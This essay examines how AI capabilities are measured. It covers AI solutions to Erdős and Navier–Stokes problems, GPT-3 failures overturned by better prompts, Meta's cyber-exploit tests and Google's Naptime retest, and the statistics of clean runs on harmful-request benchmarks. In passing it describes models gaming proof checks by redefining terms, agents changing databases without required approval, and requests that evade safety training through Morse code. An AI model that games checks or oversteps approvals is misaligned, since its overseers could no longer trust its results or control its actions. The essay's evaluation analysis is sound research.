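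People can also contribute more to a solution than the announcement suggests. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. This was elicitation, because the wording gave the model no mathematics. But a specialist who suggests the key lemma, or keeps steering the model away from approaches that look hopeless, supplies part of the proof. Readers can seldom tell elicitation from mathematical help unless the users publish their prompts. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao complained that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions".

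The grader can also make mistakes. Aletheia's own checking step let through 137 flawed proofs, more than two thirds of those that humans could grade. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, removes this risk almost entirely, but it shows only that the proof establishes the statement as written. The fifty correct but irrelevant answers would have passed such a check. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question that Bloom's site had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then told the team that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

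Another Google DeepMind project reported in May 2026 that its system had resolved 9 of 353 problem statements written in formal logic. Adamczewski and Bloom examined the nine and found that they came from seven problems, four of which the system had unambiguously resolved. It had settled two of the three parts of another problem, and only a variant of another. The proofs were valid, but proving part of a problem does not resolve the whole problem, just as a document that discloses most of an invention does not anticipate it.

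Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom designed their own test to exclude most of these explanations. Bloom chose 68 open problems that he considered difficult and interesting. Each model works alone, without internet access, and may spend up to $300 and 72 hours on a problem. A separate program then compares the statement the model proved with a trusted copy and replays the proof from scratch. Without these checks, a model could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or assume the result as an axiom. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

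The Decoder reports that a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed success rates of only one or two percent. People also seldom publicise the many failures behind other announcements. These failures matter for a claim that a model solves such problems reliably. The two successes still show that a model can solve at least one such problem, since a single properly checked proof is enough to establish that.

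### Famous problems and obscure ones

Failing to find an earlier solution is informative only if the search would probably have found one that existed. For an obscure problem, that probability can be low. Feng and colleagues found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to realise they had settled one of Erdős's questions. A counterexample that Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves the conjecture in problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. A search for papers that mention the problem would miss both. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already discovered all the AI solutions that still look new, but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

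Patent law would disregard an old thesis that no diligent searcher could find, but a tester concerned about contamination cannot ignore such sources, because a remark in a forgotten paper may still be in the training data.

An earlier proof is less likely to be overlooked if the problem is famous. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is among the best-known questions in mathematics. Specialists would hear of a correct published proof, because it would make its author famous and could win a million-dollar prize. If an AI model proves a conjecture that famous and no specialist knows of an earlier proof, that is very strong evidence that the literature contained none.

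The same reasoning applies to the unit distance problem, number 90 on Bloom's site. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in a plane. Mathematicians generally believed him, but in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Somebody would have noticed an earlier disproof, because it would have contradicted what most of the field believed. Bloom had criticised the use of his list to measure AI progress because so many of its problems were obscure. He and Adamczewski nevertheless describe the solutions to this problem and two other famous ones, numbers 146 and 183, as a watershed.

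If a problem is famous, no one will have fully solved it before without specialists knowing, but earlier work may have come close. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to existing methods that everyone had overlooked may solve even a notoriously hard problem. To judge how much a model invented, specialists have to compare its proof with the methods they already knew.

Problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had tried to prove the conjecture and got stuck. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price gave the problem to ChatGPT without knowing its history. Price has little or no university training in mathematics and says he cannot verify such proofs himself, so he is unlikely to have supplied the idea. Lichtman, Tao and others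 later joined him and Barreto in writing up the result. Nature reports that, unlike other AI solutions, this one used a strategy that surprised specialists. Retrieval, hidden human help and a grading mistake are all unlikely explanations for this success, so it is better evidence of invention than a larger number of solutions to forgotten problems.

### Who found the route to Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that about 10,000 AI agents reached the solution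 88 hours after the first agent started work, and that turning it into a computer-checked Lean proof took another 17 hours.

The dispute that followed was about where the method came from, not whether the proof is right. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using a smooth outside force to produce blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Buckmaster says they succeeded on August 15. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he had been putting drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and knew of almost nobody else using a force this way. He wrote that learning OpenAI's result also used a force was "a bright red flag". He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the Codex sessions and says he got no answer. He wrote that he did not know whether the company had used his data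 and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI acknowledges that it started work on September 1 after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it later realised the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. At first it said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later partly withdrew this qualification, saying that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months, the period that mattered most, could not have influenced the system, even through training. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the two approaches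 "appear to be different", which Buckmaster disputes.

Both teams used a general strategy that others had developed. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes OpenAI's solution as closely related to a strategy that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested.

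OpenAI's account explains how its agents could have thought of using an outside force without a tip. The official statement of the prize problem has four versions, two of which allow such a force, and the company says it gave all four to different groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. But outsiders cannot use the proof to check the claim about training data, and Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

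Even if his suspicion were correct, the system could not have copied a finished solution from the pair, because they had solved the Euler problem but not Navier–Stokes. It would deserve less credit for choosing the route, but it would still have carried the idea through to a harder problem. OpenAI's staff also helped choose the route. After the agents produced blowup in the Euler equations without any outside force, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful findings between groups. The proof therefore shows what thousands of copies of the model can do together with millions of dollars' worth of computing and people directing the search, but not that one copy could have found the proof from the problem statement alone.

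## Reported failures of GPT-3 and of cyber tests that better methods overturned

In the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave a limited group of users access to GPT-3, a language model that only continued whatever text a user typed. To get it to answer a question, users typed a few questions with their answers, added a new question, and let the model continue the pattern. Several of the failures these users reported came from the text they had given the model.

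### Nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, from July 2020, Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access to GPT-3, tested it using OpenAI's suggested default prompt, which consisted of five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 correctly answered many common-sense questions, such as how many legs a frog has. Lacker then tried questions that nobody would normally ask, and GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

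Lacker warned that a different prompt could change the results drastically, and that his own prompt contained no examples of nonsense questions. Every answer in his prompt was a plain statement of fact, so GPT-3 was most likely to continue with another. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an introduction about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 refused to say how many bonks are in a quoit.

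Cammarata had tried few prompts and thought he might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea on new questions. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Sabeti reports that GPT-3 identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. Both figures matter because a program that rejected everything would score perfectly on the nonsense questions. Most of the mistakes were on sensible questions that nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

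Sabeti scored GPT-3 slightly generously. It first rejected a question about how a hard drive works. He noticed that both of his examples beginning with "how" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the corrected answer. GPT-3 also rejected all three of his sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii, apparently because one of his nonsense examples had mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that prompts like this got GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not the questions made sense. Davis (2022) tested this with a prompt that also allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 classified the question "Are there any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand?" as nonsense. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded from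 his small sample that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

Cammarata's prompt disproved the claim that GPT-3 could not reject a nonsense question. It did not show that GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense in general. Davis's results are evidence that it could not, although his prompt had far fewer examples than Sabeti's.

*The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, includes a reminder posted that July by the pseudonymous writer Gwern: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means drawing outputs from a model. Even a correct output may not prove knowledge, since it may come from luck or from a shortcut such as rejecting anything unusual.

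Gwern added that when GPT-3 failed at a task, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked in the end. His evidence for "nearly always" is his own memory of tasks he chose himself.

GPT-3's answers depended on its settings as well as the prompt. The "temperature" setting controlled how much randomness went into its choice of words. At zero, the model gave the same answer every time, so repeating a question added no evidence. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that this answer could be wrong even when drawing several varied answers and ranking them would almost always have produced the right one.

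### "Let's think step by step"

Two years later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) published the best-known demonstration that wording matters, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer would normally begin, and the model continued with a chain of reasoning. They then included this reasoning in a second prompt to get the final answer. The model's weights did not change.

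| Test | Correct without the sentence | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

A model that has to answer at once must do the whole calculation before it writes its first word. If it writes out the intermediate results, it can use them in the next step. This helps with arithmetic but does little for questions such as where people keep toy cars.

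Kojima and colleagues checked whether just any extra text would have the same effect. On MultiArith, "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5 percent and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 percent, both close to the original score. The shorter "Let's think" scored 57.5 percent.

Some of the gains on other tests came from the way the team extracted answers. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several unstated steps, the score rose from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But when the team ended the original prompt with "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 percent without any reasoning, so the low first score was mostly due to how the prompt asked for the answer. On MultiArith, the same change raised the original score only to 22.7 percent, so most of the gain there came from the reasoning.

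Eight worked examples with their reasoning written out raised the MultiArith score to 93.0 percent, so the score with the added sentence was not the model's limit either. Methods that took more work did not always score higher, however. Another team had fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model and reached 33 percent on GSM8K, less than text-davinci-002 scored with one extra sentence, though the two models had different training.

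Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, even when the user doesn't ask them to, so testers are now less likely to underestimate a model in this way.

### Meta's cyber test and Google's retest

A similar reversal took place in cybersecurity, where underestimating a model could have worse consequences. In *CyberSecEval 2* (April 2024), Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues published Meta's tests of whether language models could exploit software flaws. They wanted to track progress because a breakthrough could have "substantial implications for cybersecurity and AI policy".

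A generator wrote most of the test programs, which were short and each contained a flaw. The model read the source code and had to supply an input that exploited the flaw. Because the programs were new, a model could not have memorised the solutions. The generator also produced a working solution for each program, so the testers knew that the tests were solvable, but not whether their procedure would bring out the ability in a model that had it.

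One group of tests involved buffer overflows, in which a program copies too much text into a fixed-size stretch of memory and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. A model got half a point for overwriting a neighbouring number and a full point for changing it to a value in the required range. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 points. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "have a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence "in their present states".

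Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software, repeated some of the tests. They objected that Meta had prompted models to give only an answer, with no room to reason and no chance to run the program. They had built a scaffold called Naptime that let a model work as human specialists do, by forming a guess, trying it and correcting it. The model could browse the code, do calculations in Python and watch the program run in a debugger, and an automatic check showed it whether it had succeeded. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

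They first ran Meta's original prompt and got similarly low scores, so the gain did not come from a change in the model since Meta's tests. They then varied the method and the number of attempts, keeping the best result from each set. On the buffer overflow tests, the scores out of 1 were:

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
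|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Google announced gains of "up to 20x" by comparing Meta's published score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo with the 1.00 in the last column. That comparison mixes the effect of the scaffold with the effect of nineteen extra attempts. When the number of attempts was equal, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 with one attempt and from 0.20 to 1.00, a fivefold gain, with twenty.

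Extra attempts alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.18, while the Naptime scaffold alone raised it by 0.69. Each success gained from the extra attempts earned only half a point, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.5 with further attempts using Meta's prompt. Naptime gave the model both tools and more room to reason, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Meta had also tested GPT-4 Turbo, so none of the gain came from using a newer model. With Meta's prompt and one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but with Naptime and twenty attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21. A government watching Meta's buffer overflow scores for signs of a breakthrough would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

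On a second group of tests, the model had to make a program crash by corrupting its memory. Part of the low score came from how Meta detected success. Memory errors do not always crash a program, so Glazunov and Brand added a standard tool that catches them. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32, with the same prompt and a single attempt. With twenty attempts, it scored 0.42. Using Naptime, it scored 0.36 with one attempt and 0.76 with twenty.

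They then found that many of these programs had an unintended, easier solution: an unexpected character was enough to crash them. After they removed this shortcut, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Better methods had revealed successes that Meta's test missed, along with some that were too easy to count.

The two teams disagreed less about the practical danger than about the scores. Glazunov and Brand called what the models had done "admittedly rather basic" and thought substantial progress was still needed before such tools would affect their daily work. The retest overturned some of the scores behind Meta's judgement that models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity in early 2024, but it didn't overturn the judgement itself.

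Google Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* reports that Naptime's successor soon found a flaw in a widely used open-source program that others had already tested heavily. The team cautioned that a fuzzer, an older kind of tool that runs a program on many varied inputs, would probably have been at least as effective.

By 2026 evaluators were studying attacks on real software. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), who test the cyber abilities of Anthropic's models, had spent months writing about flaws unknown to a program's maintainers. In June they turned to flaws that maintainers had disclosed and fixed but that remained on many unpatched devices. An attacker can find such a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. For evaluators in late 2026, how fast a model can turn a patch into an attack matters more than its score on a short artificial program.

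### Measuring the gains in training compute

A sentence that adds 61 percentage points on MultiArith is hard to compare with a scaffold that adds 0.69 on a buffer overflow test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing such improvements by how much more computing power developers would have needed in the original training to achieve them.

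Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches performance p, and a better prompt or a tool raises this to p\*. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the compute needed to train a model that reaches p\* without the prompt or tool.

For example, Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their number of parameters. On GSM8K, the smaller version did better with step-by-step prompting than the larger one did without it. Step-by-step prompting therefore improved the smaller version's score by at least as much as increasing its training compute about ninefold (540/62) would have.

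Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than 5, meaning that anyone who applied one to a released model would get the performance of a plain model trained with more than five times the compute. Some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than one percent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers might leave a safety buffer by introducing safeguards before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

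The figures are too rough to set the size of such a buffer. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers by other researchers, who had reasons to choose tests on which their methods did well. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a test. One of their calculations for a mathematics test gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they considered some of these estimates implausibly high. The gain from step-by-step prompting was smaller when they recalculated it with data from newer models. If a model cannot do a task at all without a tool, no amount of training compute gives a meaningful comparison.

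The gains were also uneven. Researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, among other tools. It gained more than 20 points on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge, but it did not translate significantly better.

### Failures that nobody overturned

People remember Lacker's questions and Meta's scores partly because someone overturned the findings based on them. A tester who tries ten more prompts without success usually has nothing to publish. These cases therefore cannot show how likely the next null result is to be overturned, just as litigated patents cannot show how many patents in general are invalid.

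The reported failures were also a biased sample. According to the comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, critics shared bad outputs even more eagerly than enthusiasts shared good ones, and Lacker's post became a favourite. Selecting failures makes some reversals inevitable. Suppose two equally good prompts each fail on 30 of 100 questions, and 15 of those questions are the same. A critic publishes the 30 failures from the first prompt. Someone then tries the second prompt and "overturns" 15 of them, although it also fails on 15 questions that the first prompt got right.

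Some failures persisted even with better methods. Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's best score on the buffer overflow tests only from 0.19 to 0.21, while GPT-4 Turbo solved them all. Glazunov and Brand thought a model needed a certain level of ability before it could coordinate the tools. Kojima and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting did not help small models. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 study that tried four scaffolds on tasks a model might need to survive on its own, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. None completed any of the harder tasks.

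*AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (2024) tested six models using the same loop, in which each model criticised its own attempts and tried again. Although the method was the same, OpenAI's o1-preview was significantly better than the older GPT-4o at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, so it did without prompting some of what testers once had to prompt models to do.

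A later model's success does not refute a claim that an earlier model lacked a capability. If a critic wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 could not do a certain kind of arithmetic, and a newer model now can, the critic may still have been right about GPT-3. The new success refutes only the broader claim that language models cannot do this arithmetic.

Even persistent failures can later be overturned. Neither Meta's prompt nor Glazunov and Brand's first version mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its failure may also have been partly due to the prompt.

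A fair count would start from a list of reported failures drawn up before anyone knew which would be overturned. Testers would then retry each one on the same version of the model, with a fixed budget of time and attempts, and publish every result. They would separately record the failures that a better method overcame, those that only a newer model overcame, and those that remained.

They would also need fresh questions of the same kind. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reported that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to label training data, and raised the suspicion that they were correcting GPT-3's published mistakes by hand. It retested questions that GPT-3 had got wrong in January to see whether the answers had changed. By then, a correct answer might have been memorised.

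The Naptime retest met some of these conditions. It used existing tests, included two of the models Meta had tested, and reported the disappointing results along with the good ones. But it covered only two of Meta's categories. It omitted attacks on databases, for example, where GPT-4 Turbo had scored 20 percent and most models had scored zero.

OpenAI has withdrawn the versions of GPT-3 that Lacker, Sabeti and Kojima's team used, so nobody outside the company can now count how many of the remaining failures a better prompt would have overturned.

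## What 520 prompts without a harmful output establish

AdvBench is a public list of 520 harmful requests that researchers use to test whether a model's safety training holds. Suppose a developer puts all 520 to a new model and gets no harmful output. The developer can then calculate an upper limit on the model's harm rate, but only if the prompts are independent of one another and resemble the requests the developer is worried about.

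### The highest rate that a clean run allows

Let p be the model's harm rate, the probability that a prompt of this kind produces a harmful output. If the prompts are independent trials, the model gets through one of them cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through all 520 with probability (1 − p)<sup>520</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

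- (1 − p)<sup>520</sup> = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/520</sup> ≈ 0.0057

The developer can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the harm rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. The confidence level means that if the true rate were above this bound, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would produce no harmful output. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how likely high rates were before the test.

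The same bound is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the "rule of three". It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58 percent. Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and reports that regulatory guidance recommends it. The review also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, ten clean prompts give an exact upper bound of 26 percent because the sample is so small, even though the model may be perfectly safe.

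The bound does not rule out harm rates that would matter in a widely used product. A model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 passes the test with probability 0.999<sup>520</sup>, or 59 percent. Reducing that probability to 5 percent takes 2,995 prompts, according to Kaur. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined had 2,100.

### Near-copies and single answers

*Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45 percent of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to others in the dataset at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 percent were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent in an equally large sample of GSM8K word problems.

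A model that refuses one request for a bomb recipe will probably refuse ten rewordings of it too, so the rewordings add little evidence. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4. The 520 prompts would then provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

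Other test sets are less repetitive. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that its 200 harmful queries amounted to 162 distinct ones, and that all the near-copies came from one set of questions about laboratory protocols. If none of the 200 produced a harmful output, correcting for the duplicates would raise the upper bound only from 1.5 to 1.8 percent.

Testers also have to decide how many answers to collect for each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the verdict from a single answer by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with the majority verdict on 20 answers to the same prompt. The two verdicts differed for about 7.5 percent of prompts. The majority verdict is itself lenient, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer 9 times out of 20 still counts as safe.

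The problem is worse for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models repeatedly on 20 office tasks and checked the database after each run for damage, such as a change made without the required approval. Among the 13 pairs of model and task in the development set that caused damage at least once, a single run caused none 80 percent of the time. (The figure for a second set was 57.5 percent, but that set had only five such pairs, which Khurdi reports is too few to confirm the first result.) The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A tester who ran that task once would have had an 84 percent chance of missing the problem. Reducing that chance to below 5 percent would take 18 independent runs.

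A published result can be hard to interpret if it does not define a trial. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The 95 percent interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic drew five answers for each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. The rate per answer is the one that bears on release, because users receive individual answers.

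### Requests the test did not sample

An upper bound applies only to the kind of prompt the testers sampled. Kaur compared the text of AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. Most users ask for ordinary things, so this difference is unsurprising and does not show whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could answer that question.

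If the tested prompts differ from the prompts that matter, a run without harmful outputs may not be evidence about the prompts that matter. A model could refuse all 520 requests in English and comply with the same requests in Morse code. The harm rate would still be below 0.57 percent for AdvBench-style prompts but could be 100 percent for Morse code.

Testers also can't solve this by sampling more cleverly when the claim is about every possible input. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) separates claims about an average from claims about every case. Random sampling supports a claim about the average over the source the testers drew from, without assuming anything about how the model works. For claims about every case, the paper proves that a program can concentrate its errors on a small set of inputs that the testers never try. If there are a trillion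 possible inputs and the program goes wrong on a thousand of them, testers who can only query it need on the order of a billion queries to have a good chance of finding one. They can do better only if they know something about how the program works.

When the problem is narrowed to rare failures within one kind of prompt, testers can learn more from each prompt than whether the model passed or failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that a given query would produce the harmful behaviour, even when the model's actual answer was harmless. A refusal is more worrying if the model had a one in 100 chance of giving a recipe instead than if the chance was one in a billion. The highest of these probabilities rose with the number of queries sampled. After a suitable transformation, they lay close to a straight line when plotted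 against the logarithm of that number, so the team fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

They tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. This improves on counting failures, since the small test might contain none. But the method assumes that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so a forecast based on plain English requests wouldn't cover requests written in Morse code.

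### Planning a test of absence

Testers often run a fixed set of prompts and then decide what a clean result means. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse this order in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Testers first choose a threshold rate, p₀, and assume that the model succeeds at least that often. They may conclude that the rate is lower only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. Under this test, unlike in patent law, a lack of evidence counts against the developer, who has to treat the capability as present.

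If 299 independent trials produce no success, the success rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Thirty failures in a row only rule out rates above 9.5 percent at the same confidence level. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were statistically underpowered. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations had too few trials to show this at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

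A test that allows no successes can fail a model that is well below the 1 percent threshold. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 trials, for example, has about a 26 percent chance of at least one success in 299 trials. To keep the chances of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a model each below 5 percent, the testers need 628 trials and must allow up to two successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of trials with a sequential test, in which testers update their evidence after every trial and stop when it is strong enough. With the same two rates, 1 percent and 0.1 percent, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 1.009, and each success multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by ten. The testers stop when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way. That takes 326 trials if the model never succeeds, but two early successes are enough to end the test. Testing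 a model with the lower rate takes roughly 400 trials on average, compared with 628 for the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the reduction in trials at up to 40 percent when the capability is truly absent.

Testing for several capabilities at once raises the number of clean trials needed for each, since every test is another chance to miss something. One standard correction divides the permitted error among the tests. Under it, a developer who wants 95 percent confidence that none of ten conclusions of absence is wrong needs 99.5 percent confidence in each. At a 1 percent threshold, that takes 528 clean trials per capability, eight more than a set of 520 provides.

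### Comparing a clean run with one failure

The likelihood ratio measures how much the result should change anyone's mind, which an upper bound does not. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the harm rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. A model with the higher rate would produce 520 harmless answers 0.54 percent of the time, and a model with the lower rate would do so 7.4 percent of the time, nearly 14 times as often. Observing 520 harmless answers therefore lowers the chance that the model has the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent.

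Kaur works this out for a range of rates, each time comparing a harm rate p with half of it, because safety reports most commonly claim a reduction of 50 percent. For n prompts, the likelihood ratios are:

- no harmful outputs: [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]<sup>n</sup>
- one harmful output: 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]<sup>n−1</sup>

The table gives the results for 520 prompts, with Kaur's figures converted from bits to odds.

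| Higher rate (p) | Chance that a model with this rate passes | No harmful outputs favours | One harmful output favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | lower rate, 13.7 to 1 | lower rate, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | lower rate, 3.7 to 1 | lower rate, 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | lower rate, 1.3 to 1 | higher rate, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | lower rate, 1.03 to 1 | higher rate, 1.95 to 1 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | lower rate, 1.003 to 1 | higher rate, 1.99 to 1 |

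A clean run is strong evidence at the top of the table but almost worthless at the bottom, where models with either rate would nearly always pass. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 0.13 percent, and that the clean run is stronger above that rate. She uses this calculation to argue against critics who regard safety benchmarks as close to worthless.

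Her arithmetic is right, but the comparison is less surprising than it sounds. A model with a harm rate of 1 percent should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one also suggests that the rate is lower. For any rate above about 0.27 percent, zero and one harmful outputs are both evidence that the true rate is lower, and zero is the stronger evidence. The two results point in opposite directions, with zero still the stronger evidence, only for rates between 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

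The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, a run without a harmful output must be 100 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. By Kaur's formula, distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from half that rate then takes 915 prompts. The same comparison takes 9,204 prompts for 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent.

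Both hypotheses in these comparisons describe models that produce harmful outputs. The safer model in the first row produces one per 200 prompts. For insults or bad medical advice, which do limited harm each time, the developer wants to establish that the rate is lower. But if the worry is that a model can design a pathogen, the developer needs to know whether any method available to an attacker can get it to do so, and comparing a 1 percent rate with a 0.5 percent rate does not answer that.

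### From harm rates to detection rates

The same formula works for capabilities if detection rates replace the harm rates. Let q be the detection rate of one complete attempt at elicitation. If the testers grade the answers correctly, a model without the capability never succeeds, so the likelihood ratio after n independent attempts without a success is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

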